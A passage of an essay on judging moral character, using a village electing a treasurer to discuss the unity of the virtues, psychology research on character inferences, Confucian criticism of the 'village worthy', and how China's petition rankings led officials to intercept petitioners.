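A murderer who takes great risks to kill someone looks like a counterexample. Philippa Foot, a British philosopher who helped revive the study of the virtues, replied by comparing the word "courage" to the word "poison", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *foot on courageous wrongdoers* (2009). Arsenic is a poison, but it doesn't act as one everywhere. Similarly, courage is a power to produce good action, and the murderer has it, but it doesn't operate as a virtue when he uses it for a bad end. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, summarising Foot's work, gives a stricter version in which courage requires steady pursuit of a good aim in the face of danger, so the murderer is merely daring.

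The two versions differ on what to call the murderer. Under both, an evaluator can see boldness from the outside but can't tell whether it is doing any good without knowing its purpose.

The unity thesis is harder to reconcile with admirable people who have obvious faults. In *What Knowledge Is Necessary for Virtue?*, Bailey cites Gandhi, who seems to have been too controlling of his sons. If each virtue implies all the others, Gandhi must have lacked the fortitude people particularly admire in him, which Bailey finds highly counterintuitive. A defender of Aristotle can answer that Gandhi's fortitude was real but imperfect. That is reasonable, but it implies that almost nobody has a complete virtue, and evaluators have to choose among actual people.

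Susan Wolf defends a weaker thesis, that possessing one virtue perfectly requires the knowledge that the other virtues require. Virtue involves knowing what matters, and the importance of one thing depends on the importance of others. For example, nobody can know exactly how much to spare a friend's feelings without knowing how much the truth matters. But knowledge alone doesn't produce action. A villager may understand that somebody should report the miller and be too frightened to do it. The thesis is therefore more useful for finding faults than for certifying people. If Hugh sees nothing wrong with hiding a theft, he has probably also misunderstood what peace among neighbours is worth.

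Badhwar disputes the premise that practical wisdom extends across a person's whole life, which Badhwar calls globalism. A person may be generous with students but not with siblings, or just in a courtroom but not in a classroom. Aristotle mentions people who are cowards in war but face the loss of money with confidence. On Badhwar's view, the virtues are united only within an area of life, if at all. Someone who is brave about money would have the other virtues concerned with money, but perhaps none of those concerned with battle.

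This version would give the villagers some usable evidence. Ruth spoke up about stolen harvest money, and the post involves looking after a fund, so her courage is evidence from the right area, while Hugh's patience about hedges is not. It is hard to decide where an area ends, though, since a person might be scrupulous with cash and careless with grain.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett used Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* to examine a person whose feelings are better than his principles. Huck is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As Jim gets closer to freedom, Huck's conscience troubles him. He believes that Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and that helping Jim is robbing her. Jim's plan to get his children out of slavery, by stealing them if necessary, shocks Huck further. He sets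 off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways ask whether his companion is white or black, he says white. Huck never concludes that slavery is wrong. He thinks he has failed in his duty out of weakness, and decides not to bother about right and wrong in future.

Aristotle could say that Huck has a natural virtue without the wisdom to guide it. That explains why Huck can't defend what he did and might not do it again, but on this view he deserves little credit for the best thing about him.

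Wolf's thesis raises the question of what Huck knows. He couldn't say that Jim's freedom matters more than Miss Watson's property, yet he acts as if he knew it. If feelings can contain knowledge of what matters, then Huck has some of that knowledge while sincerely believing the opposite. That is hard to reconcile with the view that such knowledge is unified.

Dividing life into areas doesn't help either. Huck's sympathy and his principles conflict over a single act.

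Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the Nazi SS, who praised his officers for carrying out mass murder and remaining decent. Himmler treated pity as a weakness to overcome. His strong sense of duty made him more dangerous, whereas Jim stayed free because Huck's sense of duty gave way. Bennett thinks people should keep checking their principles against their sympathies, though he doesn't conclude that feelings should always override principles.

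Anyone who judged Huck by his professed opinions about slavery would think badly of him, and Huck thinks badly of himself for failing to live up to them. Someone who judged him by his sympathy would think better of him but learn little about his truthfulness, since he lies skillfully to the two men. A character in a novel can show only that such a mixture is possible, not how common it is or whether people expect it.

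### What people infer from moral character

The blog post *What's up with the unity of the virtues?* (2021) quotes an argument that people must believe in some kind of unity among the virtues, because they are surprised to meet someone who is truly courageous but also cruel. The blogger replies that such combinations aren't surprising, since hypocrisy and moral complexity are common. In any case, surprise is evidence of what people expect, which could be wrong. Psychologists have studied these expectations by giving people some information about a person and asking what else they would conclude.

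In seven studies reported in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*, Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014) found that moral character usually influenced overall impressions of people more than warmth did. Earlier theories had often treated the two as the same thing. Moral character includes honesty, fairness and loyalty, while warmth includes being sociable, playful and easygoing. When participants rated people they knew and US presidents, purely moral traits explained almost eight times as much of the variation in overall impressions as purely warm traits, after the researchers allowed for the overlap between the two.

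The researchers also ran experiments in which they varied the two kinds of trait separately for 12 social roles, from surgeon to shop cashier. Moral traits had more influence in 75% of the roles and about the same in the rest. The researchers then analysed 235 obituaries from the *New York Times*. Information about character explained more than two and a half times as much of the variation in readers' impressions as information about warmth, although warmth also contributed independently.

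These results make the villagers' rule look odd, because people generally don't think well of a man they know to be pleasant but dishonest. The participants, however, learned about the person's honesty from the researchers or from knowing him, while the villagers had only the quarrels to go on. The villagers may well have cared more about honesty than their rule suggests.

People also treat some acts as more revealing of character than others. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* cites research by Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier that compared hitting a coworker in a fit of anger with muttering a racial slur at a coworker. People might consider the hitting more wrong, but participants saw the slur as much stronger evidence of bad character.

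### From bad behaviour to incompetence

Moral judgements also affect judgements of ability. In a pilot study for *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2018), 80% of 98 people said that immoral behaviour in private life reveals nothing about competence at work. But in six subsequent studies, with 1,567 participants in total, people did infer competence from such behaviour.

In one of the studies, which involved 490 students, some read about men who had behaved well or badly outside work, for example by caring for an elderly parent or neglecting one. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the men who had behaved well at 7.40 for competence at their jobs and the others at 4.57, a gap of 1.83 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Other students read that a man had been quick or slow to learn a hobby such as painting or swimming. This made a difference of only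 0.22 standard deviations, although it seems more relevant to ability.

The pattern held when participants believed they were judging real people. A student who had supposedly cheated in a laboratory task scored 4.13 out of 7 for competence as a student and employee, compared with 5.14 when participants had no moral information about the student. A student who had passed up the chance to cheat scored 5.18, almost the same as when they had no moral information. In another study, participants watched a video of a man who received $40 because another player had trusted him with $10. They rated his competence 5.23 out of 10 if he kept all the money and 8.16 if he shared it, a gap of 1.64 standard deviations.

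These findings could be examples of the halo effect, in which a strong impression of someone, such as disapproval of their morals or agreement with their politics, spills over into other judgements. The halo effect alone should change judgements of all good qualities about equally. Stellar and Willer propose that people instead make a specific inference, taking bad behaviour as a sign of low social intelligence (skill in dealing with people), which they see as part of competence.

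There is some support for this. The cheat's competence ratings were still lower when the researchers allowed for how much participants liked him. In a study of 41 positive traits, information about a man's morals had the largest effect on ratings of his more social traits. Other participants saw coworkers' ratings of a man's morality or warmth and guessed how competent the coworkers thought he was. The average guess was 6.27 out of 10 when his morality score was high and 5.28 when it was low, while his warmth score made no significant difference.

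Other results fit the explanation less well. Participants who had watched the man with the $40 also guessed how well he would do at building a tower. The researchers expected his selfishness to matter more if he was working in a group than alone, but it mattered about equally. In the last study, telling participants that the man was highly socially intelligent reduced the gap in perceived competence between moral and immoral men from 0.88 points to 0.30, but the reduction was not statistically significant and may have been due to chance. The halo effect probably accounts for part of the results. Stellar and Willer also didn't test whether people who behave badly really are less competent, so it is unclear how mistaken the participants were.

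### When competence matters more

Morality matters less when people need an expert. Stasiuk, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, asked 413 people in Poland to read a story about a financial adviser, a car mechanic or a physician. The expert either solved the client's problem or made a mistake, and either wanted to help or mainly wanted to make money. Participants then rated the expert overall from −5 to 5.

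| Expert | Difference made by solving the problem | Difference made by good intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser | 4.20 | 1.71 |
| Car mechanic | 3.79 | 1.78 |
| Physician | 4.37 | 2.92 |

Experts who solved the problem received positive ratings even if they were motivated by money, and those who made a mistake received negative ratings even if they meant well. Intentions still affected the ratings in every case, most of all for the physician.

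The design may have favoured competence. The overall rating included whether participants would use the expert themselves, and a person with a broken car has an obvious reason to care about repairs. The researchers also varied whether the work succeeded, which isn't the same as the expert's skill. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin had criticised an earlier experiment for this in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart* (2016), because participants might have been responding only to a good or bad outcome.

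Judgements of competence and morality also affected each other. Participants thought less of the morals of experts who made a mistake, even though every story made clear that the expert had first assessed the client's situation carefully. They thought less of the knowledge and skills of experts who worked for profit. Their judgements of an expert's morality predicted the overall rating at least as well as their judgements of competence did. Success can therefore outweigh intentions, but the study doesn't show that people stop caring about morality when they hire someone.

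A treasurer is partly an expert, so the same thing could happen in the village. If the fund grew every year, the villagers might take the treasurer's success as a sign of honesty and never ask where the money came from.

### Traits that make bad people worse

Dedication is a conditional virtue, a trait that makes a good person better and a bad person worse. In this way it resembles speed in a horse. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas observed that a blind horse hurts itself more the faster it runs.

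In the first of four studies in *When a virtue is not a virtue*, Piazza, Goodwin and colleagues (2014) found that participants thought worse of a terrorist if he was dedicated and better of him if he was kind. The researchers call kindness a core goodness trait, because it improves people's moral opinion of anyone, and dedication a value commitment trait. In their second study, both kinds of trait improved opinions of neutral and good people. An evaluator who has met only decent people could therefore easily mistake dedication for a trait that is good in everyone.

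Piazza and colleagues found that dedication made a terrorist seem worse because it showed how committed he was to his values, not because it made him seem more effective.

The chance of success does seem to affect how people judge sociability and competence. Landy and colleagues argue that people use moral character to judge what someone intends to do, competence to judge whether that person can do it alone, and sociability to judge whether the person can recruit help. In one study, 99 students gave their impressions of hypothetical people described by pairs of adjectives, such as "honest" and "unsociable". In another, 640 people read stories about characters with good or bad goals. The table shows how much being sociable or competent improved overall impressions, in standard deviations.

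| Trait and study | Moral person | Immoral person |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable, adjectives | 1.97 | 1.12 |
| Competent, adjectives | 1.88 | 1.20 |
| Sociable, stories | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| Competent, stories | 1.63 | 0.14 |

Sociability and competence improved impressions of moral people more, but they still improved impressions of immoral people somewhat. In the stories, participants thought sociable and competent characters were more likely to reach their goals, and this improved impressions of moral characters more than twice as much as impressions of immoral ones.

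Sociability and competence counted against an immoral person when the researchers asked about them more directly. A group of 113 students said they would prefer an immoral person to be unsociable and incompetent. The students might have felt that such a person didn't deserve any advantages, so in the next study the researchers asked 225 people how learning more about a man called Mike would change their impression of him. If Mike was very immoral, participants expected to think worse of him if they learned he was sociable. The result for competence was similar but fell just short of statistical significance. If he was only slightly immoral, they expected both traits to improve their opinion a little.

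Participants also expected to think worse of the very immoral Mike if he turned out to be unsociable or incompetent. Opposite traits thus had the same effect, which his chances of success can't explain. Landy and colleagues leave the question to future research.

Moral traits don't seem to be conditional in this way. In a final study with 250 participants, people expected to think better of a very dishonest man if he was compassionate, or of a very uncompassionate man if he was honest. The improvement was 0.44 standard deviations.

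In all these studies, the researchers told participants whether the person was moral. An evaluator who relies on a conditional virtue lacks exactly that information. Suppose that a share *p* of candidates have bad aims and the rest have good ones, and that each unit of dedication, *t*, adds one unit of good or harm depending on the candidate's aims. If dedication is unrelated to aims, the average value of candidates with dedication *t* is

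(1 − 2*p*) × *t*.

If one candidate in ten has bad aims, the average is 0.8*t*, and choosing the most dedicated candidate is a good policy most of the time. When it fails, it selects the most dedicated thief. If the salary and house attract dishonest people until they make up more than half the candidates, the average becomes negative and choosing for dedication does harm, even though the candidates would look as dedicated as before.

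### How much one trait can tell

Whether people are right to infer one good quality from another depends on how often such qualities occur together. The classic evidence comes from the 1920s, when the American researchers Hartshorne and May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at home, in games and in athletic contests. Children who were honest in one setting were only slightly more likely to be honest in another, with correlations between different tests averaging about 0.2. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

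A correlation that low is little help in choosing a person. If behaviour in two settings follows bell curves with a correlation of *r*, someone who is more honest than average in one setting has a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π of being more honest than average in the other. For *r* = 0.2, that is 56%, compared with 50% by chance.

Researchers have disagreed about what the low correlations mean, and Mann, Hornuf and colleagues cite work going back to 1940 on whether honesty is a single trait. In 1963, the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed Hartshorne and May's results and found evidence of a modest general tendency to be honest. Later psychologists pointed out that a single act is a very unreliable measure of a person, just as one exam question is an unreliable measure of a student. If every pair of tests has a correlation of *r*, the total score on *k* tests correlates with the total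 on another *k* tests at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.2 and ten tests in each set, the correlation is 0.71. Someone who is more honest than average over ten varied situations then has about a 75% chance of being more honest than average over ten others. By the same reasoning, a single act correlates with a person's long-run average at √0.2, or about 0.45, at most.

Some philosophers took the low correlations as a challenge to the whole idea of character. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Experiments in Ethics* describes the problem as one for theories that expect robust traits to govern behaviour. Small features of a situation can have large effects. In an experiment Badhwar recounts, 80% of people helped a man who seemed injured pick up his books, but only 15% did so near a loud lawnmower. Badhwar replies that critics tend to forget the minority who helped anyway,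 and that pleasant surroundings may just make it easier to notice that someone needs help. A person who is kind in most everyday situations is still fairly kind.

More recent research supports a position between the two extremes. Honesty-Humility is a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. Thielmann (2023), in *Cheating to benefit others*, reports that people who score higher on it cheat less when they can gain money with no risk of detection. The relationship is moderate and holds across different kinds of reward and levels of anonymity. Markowitz (2021) gave 114 people a chance to cheat in conditions that either encouraged or discouraged it. Personality and situation both predicted honesty, but the effects of personality varied with the situation, and data from another 5,757 people supported these results.

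Inferring one virtue from another is harder than judging a single virtue, and the villagers were trying to infer overall goodness from peaceableness. The nearest figure comes from Landy and colleagues, who asked participants to rate people they knew and found a correlation of about 0.3 between ratings of sociability and morality. Taken at face value, someone more sociable than average has about a 60% chance of being more moral than average. The true figure could well be lower, because a halo effect would make the two ratings more alike. Sociability also isn't the same as avoiding quarrels, so 60% is only a rough guide to how well the village's rule would work, even if nobody tried to exploit it.

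One person can be better than another overall even if virtues are only weakly correlated. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, compare general morality to socioeconomic status, which researchers usually calculate by combining income, education, occupational prestige and wealth. Overall goodness might likewise be a total of a person's separate qualities, with no underlying trait that produces them all. The total could be high or low even if the qualities were uncorrelated, but an evaluator would then have to look at each of them to find out.

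## Communal harmony as the measure

Confucius (551–479 BCE) long ago criticised the kind of rule the villagers use to choose a treasurer. He valued harmony highly, but he distrusted a certain kind of person whom all the neighbours like, called the *xiang yuan* and usually translated as "village worthy". The only line about such people in the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, calls them thieves of virtue without explaining why (17.13).

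### The village worthy

Mencius, a Confucian teacher of the fourth century BCE, gives the explanation in a conversation with a student, Wan Zhang (*Mencius* 7B37, translated by Eno, 2016). Confucius hoped for students who would keep to the right path. If he couldn't find them, he would accept the reckless, who talk about great ambitions and fail to live up to them, or the timid, who at least refuse to do certain things. Village worthies were the only people he didn't mind seeing walk past his gate. He therefore preferred students with obvious faults to village worthies, in whom a critic could find nothing wrong.

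Wan Zhang asks Mencius how someone can be a thief of virtue if a whole village calls them good. Mencius answers that village worthies blend in with a corrupt age. They seem loyal and honest, everyone likes them, and they are sure they are right, so nobody can lead them to anything better. He compares them to weeds that look like young crops.

Scholars disagree about what is wrong with the village worthies. Angle (2009), in *What's Wrong With Those Pesky "Village Worthies"?*, a post on a Chinese philosophy blog, takes the line in the *Analects* to be about hypocrites. The saying just before it compares someone who looks stern but is weak inside to a burglar. Angle thinks the village worthies in Mencius have a different fault. They conscientiously do everything their community asks, but the community asks too little, and its praise discourages anyone from attempting more.

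Alexus McLeod, replying to Angle, finds the same complaint in *Analects* 2.7. People in Confucius's day called a son dutiful if he fed his parents, a proxy that left out respect. Confucius objected that people feed their dogs and horses too, and asked what the difference was if the son did not respect his parents.

Chris Fraser, another philosopher in the discussion, reads the village worthy as an unreflective conformist who follows local custom without any principled view of right and wrong. He also doubts the translation "thief", since the Chinese word covers other kinds of harm. On his reading, village worthies are more like vandals, because they leave everyone confused about what virtue is.

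Mencius says the village worthies think they are right, so they are probably not hypocrites, at least in his version, since hypocrites know they are wrong. Angle also took the remark as evidence that the worthies consciously hold themselves to a standard. Fraser replied that conformists think they are right too, but later agreed that the worthies weren't mindless. Another suggestion in the discussion is that village worthies believe approval makes conduct right. That would be close to value capture, in which people adopt a simplified measure as their own value.

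Which of these readings is right affects what an evaluator should do about someone like Hugh, the candidate who knew about the stolen harvest money and kept quiet. If Hugh is a hypocrite, closer investigation might expose him. If he is a conformist, his good behaviour depends on his neighbours, and he could be an honest treasurer only where the village is honest. If he is conscientious by a low standard, investigation will find nothing the villagers object to, and they would have to start expecting more of everyone, including themselves.

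### The townspeople's defence

According to Mencius, the village worthies complained in turn that the Confucians were always praising the ancients, put on airs and didn't practise what they preached. They thought people should live in their own age and be good by its standards. Fraser finds much of this convincing. Mencius can't point to a single bad act by the worthies, and Fraser suspects that the passage expresses resentment at a criticism that hurt. The worthies may even have had the more universal view, that people in any age should be good, while the Confucians were attached to the customs of one past age.

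Another participant objected that Mencius doesn't admit that they are honest, only that they seem so. Translators also differ on an important phrase that Mencius attributes to them. The Victorian translator James Legge has them say "to be good is all that is needed", which is a respectable opinion. In Eno's version they say "Getting along is good enough", which makes harmony the whole of goodness. Fraser notes that the Chinese word for "good" need not mean morally good, so the text allows either reading. The phrase is also Mencius's account of what they said, and he was their opponent.

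Mencius's charge depends on a better standard than local custom. He thought the way of the legendary kings Yao and Shun was that standard. A reader who doesn't accept that authority needs another reason to think the village's standard is too low. In Hugh's case, an obvious reason is that hiding a theft falls short of a standard the villagers already hold.

### Who does the liking

In *Analects* 13.24, a disciple asks Confucius about a man whom everyone in the neighbourhood loves. Confucius says that this isn't enough to approve of him, and that it wouldn't be enough to condemn him if everyone hated him. He thinks it is better if the good people in the neighbourhood love him and the bad people hate him.

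A made-up vote shows how much this can matter. Suppose the village has 80 honest adults and 20 dishonest ones. Ruth, who exposed the theft, has offended nearly all the dishonest villagers and a few of the honest ones. Hugh has offended nobody, though some honest villagers find him a little too careful.

| Villagers | Like Ruth | Like Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| 80 honest | 72 | 56 |
| 20 dishonest | 2 | 20 |
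| All 100 | 74 | 76 |

Hugh is more popular overall, but only because the dishonest villagers all like him. Among the honest ones, Ruth leads by 16.

Confucius's advice can help even an evaluator who doesn't know which villagers are good, although it seems circular because an evaluator who did know could skip the vote. The villagers don't need a full moral assessment of the thief's brothers to see that the brothers dislike Ruth for exposing him, and that their dislike shouldn't count against her.

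The advice would work less well as a public rule. If candidates got credit for having the right enemies, they could pick fights with whoever was already unpopular. Bad people can also dislike someone for ordinary reasons, such as rudeness.

### Soup and water

The preceding passage, *Analects* 13.23, says that a gentleman seeks harmony rather than sameness, while a petty person does the reverse. The *Zuozhuan*, an early Chinese history, explains the difference in a story set in 522 BCE. The ruler of the state of Qi says that only his courtier Liangqiu Ju is in harmony with him. The minister Yan Ying replies that Ju merely agrees with the ruler.

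Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup. The cook combines water, vinegar, salt and plums with fish or meat, adding whatever is lacking and weakening whatever is too strong. A good minister does the same for a ruler. He points out the flaws in plans the ruler approves, so that the ruler can correct them, and the merits in plans the ruler rejects. Ju, however, approves whatever the ruler approves and rejects whatever he rejects. Yan Ying says this is like seasoning water with water, and asks who would want to eat it.

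The villagers' tally measures the absence of open dispute, which Yan Ying calls sameness. It would give Ju a perfect score and count each of Yan Ying's corrections against him. Harmony in Yan Ying's sense means good relations among people who differ, and it requires some of them to speak up.

The comparison doesn't justify every objection, since a cook can also ruin a soup with too much vinegar. It also assumes that everyone involved wants a good soup. Yan Ying was defending disagreement between a ruler and a loyal minister about how to govern well, and his argument gives less support to someone who thinks the ruler should be removed.

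### China's petition rankings

For several years, Chinese authorities judged local officials partly by a measure much like the village's tally. China has a petition system, separate from the courts, through which citizens can complain to the government about official wrongdoing and other grievances. *Stability justice* (2022) cites an estimate that the government receives more than 10 million petitions a year. According to Dui Hua, a human rights organisation, many residents' disputes are with local officials, so petitioners often distrust the local offices and travel to a provincial capital or to Beijing, hoping that higher officials will be less corrupt and more sympathetic.

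Revised regulations that took effect in May 2005 required governments at every level to hold officials responsible for neglecting petitions. The same year, according to Caixin's *Papering over the Cracks* (2013), the authorities began ranking regions by how many petitioners in Beijing came from each, and punished those with many. Dui Hua reports that even one complaint in Beijing could seriously damage a local official's career.

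An official could lower the count by settling the dispute behind the complaint, or by stopping the petitioner from registering it. Many chose to stop the petitioner. Local authorities intercepted people on their way to Beijing or dragged them home. They held some in unofficial prisons known as black jails, and sent others to "study classes", labour camps or psychiatric hospitals. Yao Wenhui, a newspaper columnist whose article Dui Hua translated, wrote that superiors had come to judge officials by how many petitioners they "resolved" rather than by how many problems they resolved.

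In March 2013, the national petition office stopped issuing its ranking of provinces by "abnormal" petitions, a category that included complaints taken to Beijing outside the approved channels. Some local governments dropped their own rankings too. But in May, the Communist Party secretary of Hefei, a provincial capital in eastern China, called for the city's counties and districts to be ranked monthly from 1 June by abnormal petitions and group petitions at the provincial capital. Each month, city leaders would invite officials from the two worst areas to "tea", a euphemism for a disciplinary talk. An area's officials would have to meet the party secretary if it was in the worst two for two months running, and could lose their posts if it came last three months in a row.

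Because the areas were ranked against each other, two would always be the worst, even if complaints fell everywhere. No district could make itself safe by settling a reasonable share of its disputes, so the pressure would never ease.

### The case for ranking officials

The party secretary said the purpose was to get officials to resolve problems locally when they could. The argument has some merit, because local officials often know the facts and have the power to put things right, while a trip to Beijing is expensive for the petitioner and may achieve nothing. An official who faces no consequences for ignoring complaints may well ignore them.

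Whether pressure leads to settlements depends on how much officials lose under each option. Suppose an official loses *s* by settling a grievance, *k* by intercepting the petitioner, and *P* in penalties if the complaint reaches Beijing. A self-interested official will choose the option with the smallest loss. Raising *P* makes officials less willing to let the complaint through, but it doesn't change whether they lose less by settling than by intercepting.

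In an invented example, fair payment for a family's land costs 300,000 yuan, and sending two men to fetch the father from a railway station costs 5,000. The official will send the men whether the penalty is 10,000 yuan or 10 million. Punishing interception, however, raises its expected cost. If an official who intercepts a petitioner has a probability *q* of being fined *F*, interception costs *k* + *qF* on average, where *k* is the cost of sending the men. With a 5% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed 5.9 million yuan to make paying the family cheaper.

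The party secretary's argument therefore works best for grievances that are cheap to fix, such as a lost document or a late payment. But *“信访制度”改革* (陈, 2013), an explainer on the China Daily website, reports that the most common complaints were about unfair land seizures, housing demolition, and labour and social protection. Settling a land dispute can be expensive, and the local government is often the other party, so it may have to give up money and admit fault.

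Research on cadre evaluation, the party's system for scoring its officials, supports this picture. *Managing Social Stability* (2016) draws on a town government's meeting memos from 2001 to 2007, its annual reports, and interviews with local officials. It concludes that township governments tried to contain discontent rather than resolve it. The central government learned from petitions what was happening in the provinces, so it had passed rules to protect petitioners, but it also pressed local officials to discourage petitioning. The scoring system encouraged those officials to think about the next penalty instead of the underlying problem.

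The memos start four years before the national ranking, so the ranking may have strengthened an existing habit. Yao also argued that officials would intercept petitioners even without rankings, because petitions expose what officials have done. It is hard to say how much harm the rankings added. A direct test would compare how many grievances officials settled in areas with and without a ranking, but petition counts can't be used for this because they fall whether a family receives its money or is held in a black jail.

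### After the rankings

In November 2013, the national petition office announced broader reforms, including online petitions, and promised to punish every illegal interception it discovered. China abolished its re-education labour camps the following month. This was the right kind of change because it made suppression harder, but some of it seems to have taken other forms.

*Stability justice* reports that courts became an alternative way to manage petitioners as the leadership restricted violent methods. The researchers interviewed judges and prosecutors and analysed published judgments for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", the charge petitioners most often face. Petitioners spent longer in detention before trial than other defendants, received longer prison sentences and were less likely to get probation. Courts were also more likely to detain them before politically sensitive dates.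 Some petitioners may have behaved more disruptively than other defendants in ways the judgments don't record, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

Removing a ranking from the official rules may not end it either. For *The "Invisible Evaluation"*, Zhao (2026) interviewed more than 30 county and township officials in three provinces about recent efforts to reduce their paperwork. One county cut its formal targets for townships from nearly 80 in 2021 to 19 in 2025. County departments then passed on many of the old tasks by telephone, in documents without official numbers, or in chat groups they later deleted. Some departments still posted rankings of the townships, though these rankings had no official weight. Township officials took them seriously because the same departments allocated project funding and scored part of the formal evaluation.

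Zhao's explanation is that the county departments still had to meet targets set from above and needed the townships' help. When one county's agriculture bureau no longer had to report on land transfers, it stopped pressing the townships about them. Zhao studied evaluation in general, not petitions, and found interviewees through personal referrals, so the research can't show how common hidden petition rankings are. But it suggests why ending the national ranking might have had little effect on a city whose officials still felt pressure to keep petitioners at home.

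Official policy now emphasises mediation. A national directive of February 2025, which the petition office of Yuzhong District in Chongqing (2026) forwarded to its staff, calls for trying mediation first in suitable cases to preserve "social harmony and stability". Unlike interception, mediation can settle a dispute, but a mediator under pressure to report success might push a petitioner into a bad bargain. The petition office of Dongcheng District in Beijing admitted in its report for 2025 that some units put more effort into screening for disputes than into settling them, and that a high share of petitions were still repeats.

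Removals from the capital also continue. Before a major party meeting in October 2026, Radio Free Asia's *五中全会前北京戒备 民兵守桥武警巡街* (2026) reported the removal of petitioners from Beijing and an order restricting the movements of an army veteran in Shandong. The removals may have had more to do with security around the meeting than with anyone's performance score.

### How people judge those who break the peace

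Chinese officials had careers to protect, but people with much less at stake can also turn against someone who makes trouble for a good reason. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) tested whether this depends on what the people judging have done themselves. In one of the experiments, as described in Minson and Monin's *Do-Gooder Derogation*, participants saw a set of burglary suspects in which the evidence pointed to the only Black man. They then evaluated someone who had supposedly done the same task earlier and had either accused the Black man or refused to choose, calling the task offensive.

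Participants who only observed preferred the person who refused to accuse the Black suspect, but those who had already accused the suspect themselves preferred the person who had done the same. The accusers seemed to dislike the rebel because they expected the rebel to dislike them, and they disliked the rebel less if they first had a chance to affirm their own worth.

If this is right, the villagers most hostile to Ruth should be those who also saw the accounts and said nothing. But the finding is in doubt. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the work, both unsuccessful. One was part of a large 2015 project on the reproducibility of psychology, and the other was a student project that Boyce and colleagues reported in 2023. A replication can fail because of its sample or materials, but after two failures the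 original result isn't strong enough to rely on.

Minson and Monin studied a more everyday case: how meat-eaters see vegetarians. In their first study, 47 meat-eating students rated the morality of both groups on a scale from −3 to 3. They gave vegetarians 0.53 and non-vegetarians 0.21, a gap of 0.32. They expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89, about nine times as large. When the students then wrote three words that came to mind about vegetarians, 47% included at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". The more superior they expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative their words were, with a correlation of −0.52.

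So the students thought vegetarians slightly more moral than other people but were still irritated by them. The 47% may be too high as a general figure, because the students wrote their words just after answering questions about how vegetarians would judge them.

The second study tested whether such questions make a difference. It had 255 meat-eating students rate vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence. Some considered how vegetarians would judge them before giving their ratings, and the rest considered this afterwards. On a seven-point scale where higher scores are more negative, those who thought about being judged first gave an average of 3.79, compared with 3.62 for the others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Both averages are on the favourable side of the midpoint, so the threat of criticism made the students less positive about vegetarians but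 not hostile.

The students who considered the criticism first were also slightly less supportive of eating meat afterwards (4.92 against 5.15), although this difference could easily be due to chance. Thinking about the criticism may have persuaded some of them. Or, as Minson and Monin suggest, the other students may have defended meat more strongly because they had just been reminded of the criticism.

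Expecting a moral reproach can lower people's opinion of whoever might make it, even if that person says nothing. The effect was small, the participants were American students, and eating meat is very different from hiding a theft. An evaluator should still be cautious about complaints that an honest person is self-righteous, especially from people whom that honesty embarrasses.

Some hostility to dissenters has a better basis. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff*, found that people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. Writing an essay in praise of fairness, rather than loyalty, also made online workers more likely to report another worker's careless work.

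Loyalty is a virtue too, and a villager who thinks Ruth should have spoken to the thief privately before accusing him at a meeting may be weighing it against fairness. That is a moral disagreement, and it needn't involve judging her by a single criterion. The experiments measured people's willingness to report, not what their communities thought of them afterwards, so they don't show how often condemnation of whistleblowers comes from loyalty and how often from embarrassment. (People can also punish dissent from opinions that they privately reject themselves, which is a problem of ideological conformity.)

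### When harmony is a fair sign of goodness

A lack of complaints tells an evaluator something only if people with a grievance would probably have complained. Suppose that half of all villages have a serious hidden wrong, and that a village without one goes through a given year quietly 90% of the time. If complaining is safe, a village with a hidden wrong might be quiet only 30% of the time. The probability that a quiet village has nothing to hide is then

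0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

If complaining is dangerous, so that villages with a hidden wrong are quiet 80% of the time, the probability that a quiet village has no hidden wrong falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The quiet is then hardly evidence, though the two villages would look the same to a visitor.

How disputes ended also matters. When two families stop arguing about a boundary because someone listened to both and found a line they could accept, the peace is good evidence that this person is patient and probably fair, and the arrangement can still be defended if an outsider questions it. Peace is not evidence of anyone's goodness if one family stopped arguing out of fear of the other. An evaluator can often find out which happened by speaking privately to whoever had less power in the dispute.

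The same questions apply to a person's reputation for being easy to get along with. That reputation means more if it comes partly from people who have had to hear unwelcome news from that person, or who have disagreed with them and suffered no harm for it. Yan Ying could have offered this kind of evidence, unlike Liangqiu Ju. Hugh can't offer it either, because the villagers know only that he has never quarrelled with anyone.

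## Ideological conformity as the measure

Suppose the villagers stop counting quarrels and choose their next treasurer by the candidates' opinions. The main question that year is whether to fence off the common pasture and divide it among the families. Most people say that nobody decent could want a fence, so the villagers decide to elect someone who opposes it. They are now judging by ideological conformity, the professing and displaying of opinions that a group requires.

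### Belief, professed belief and conduct

The villagers could use a test like this to learn what candidates believe, what they say they believe, or how they behave. Hugh sincerely thinks common property belongs to everyone, yet he kept quiet when he saw a man stealing the harvest money. Ruth, who exposed the theft, thinks private fields would feed more people. A third candidate, Martin, has no view about the pasture but wants the house that comes with the post, so he denounces the fence whenever he can.

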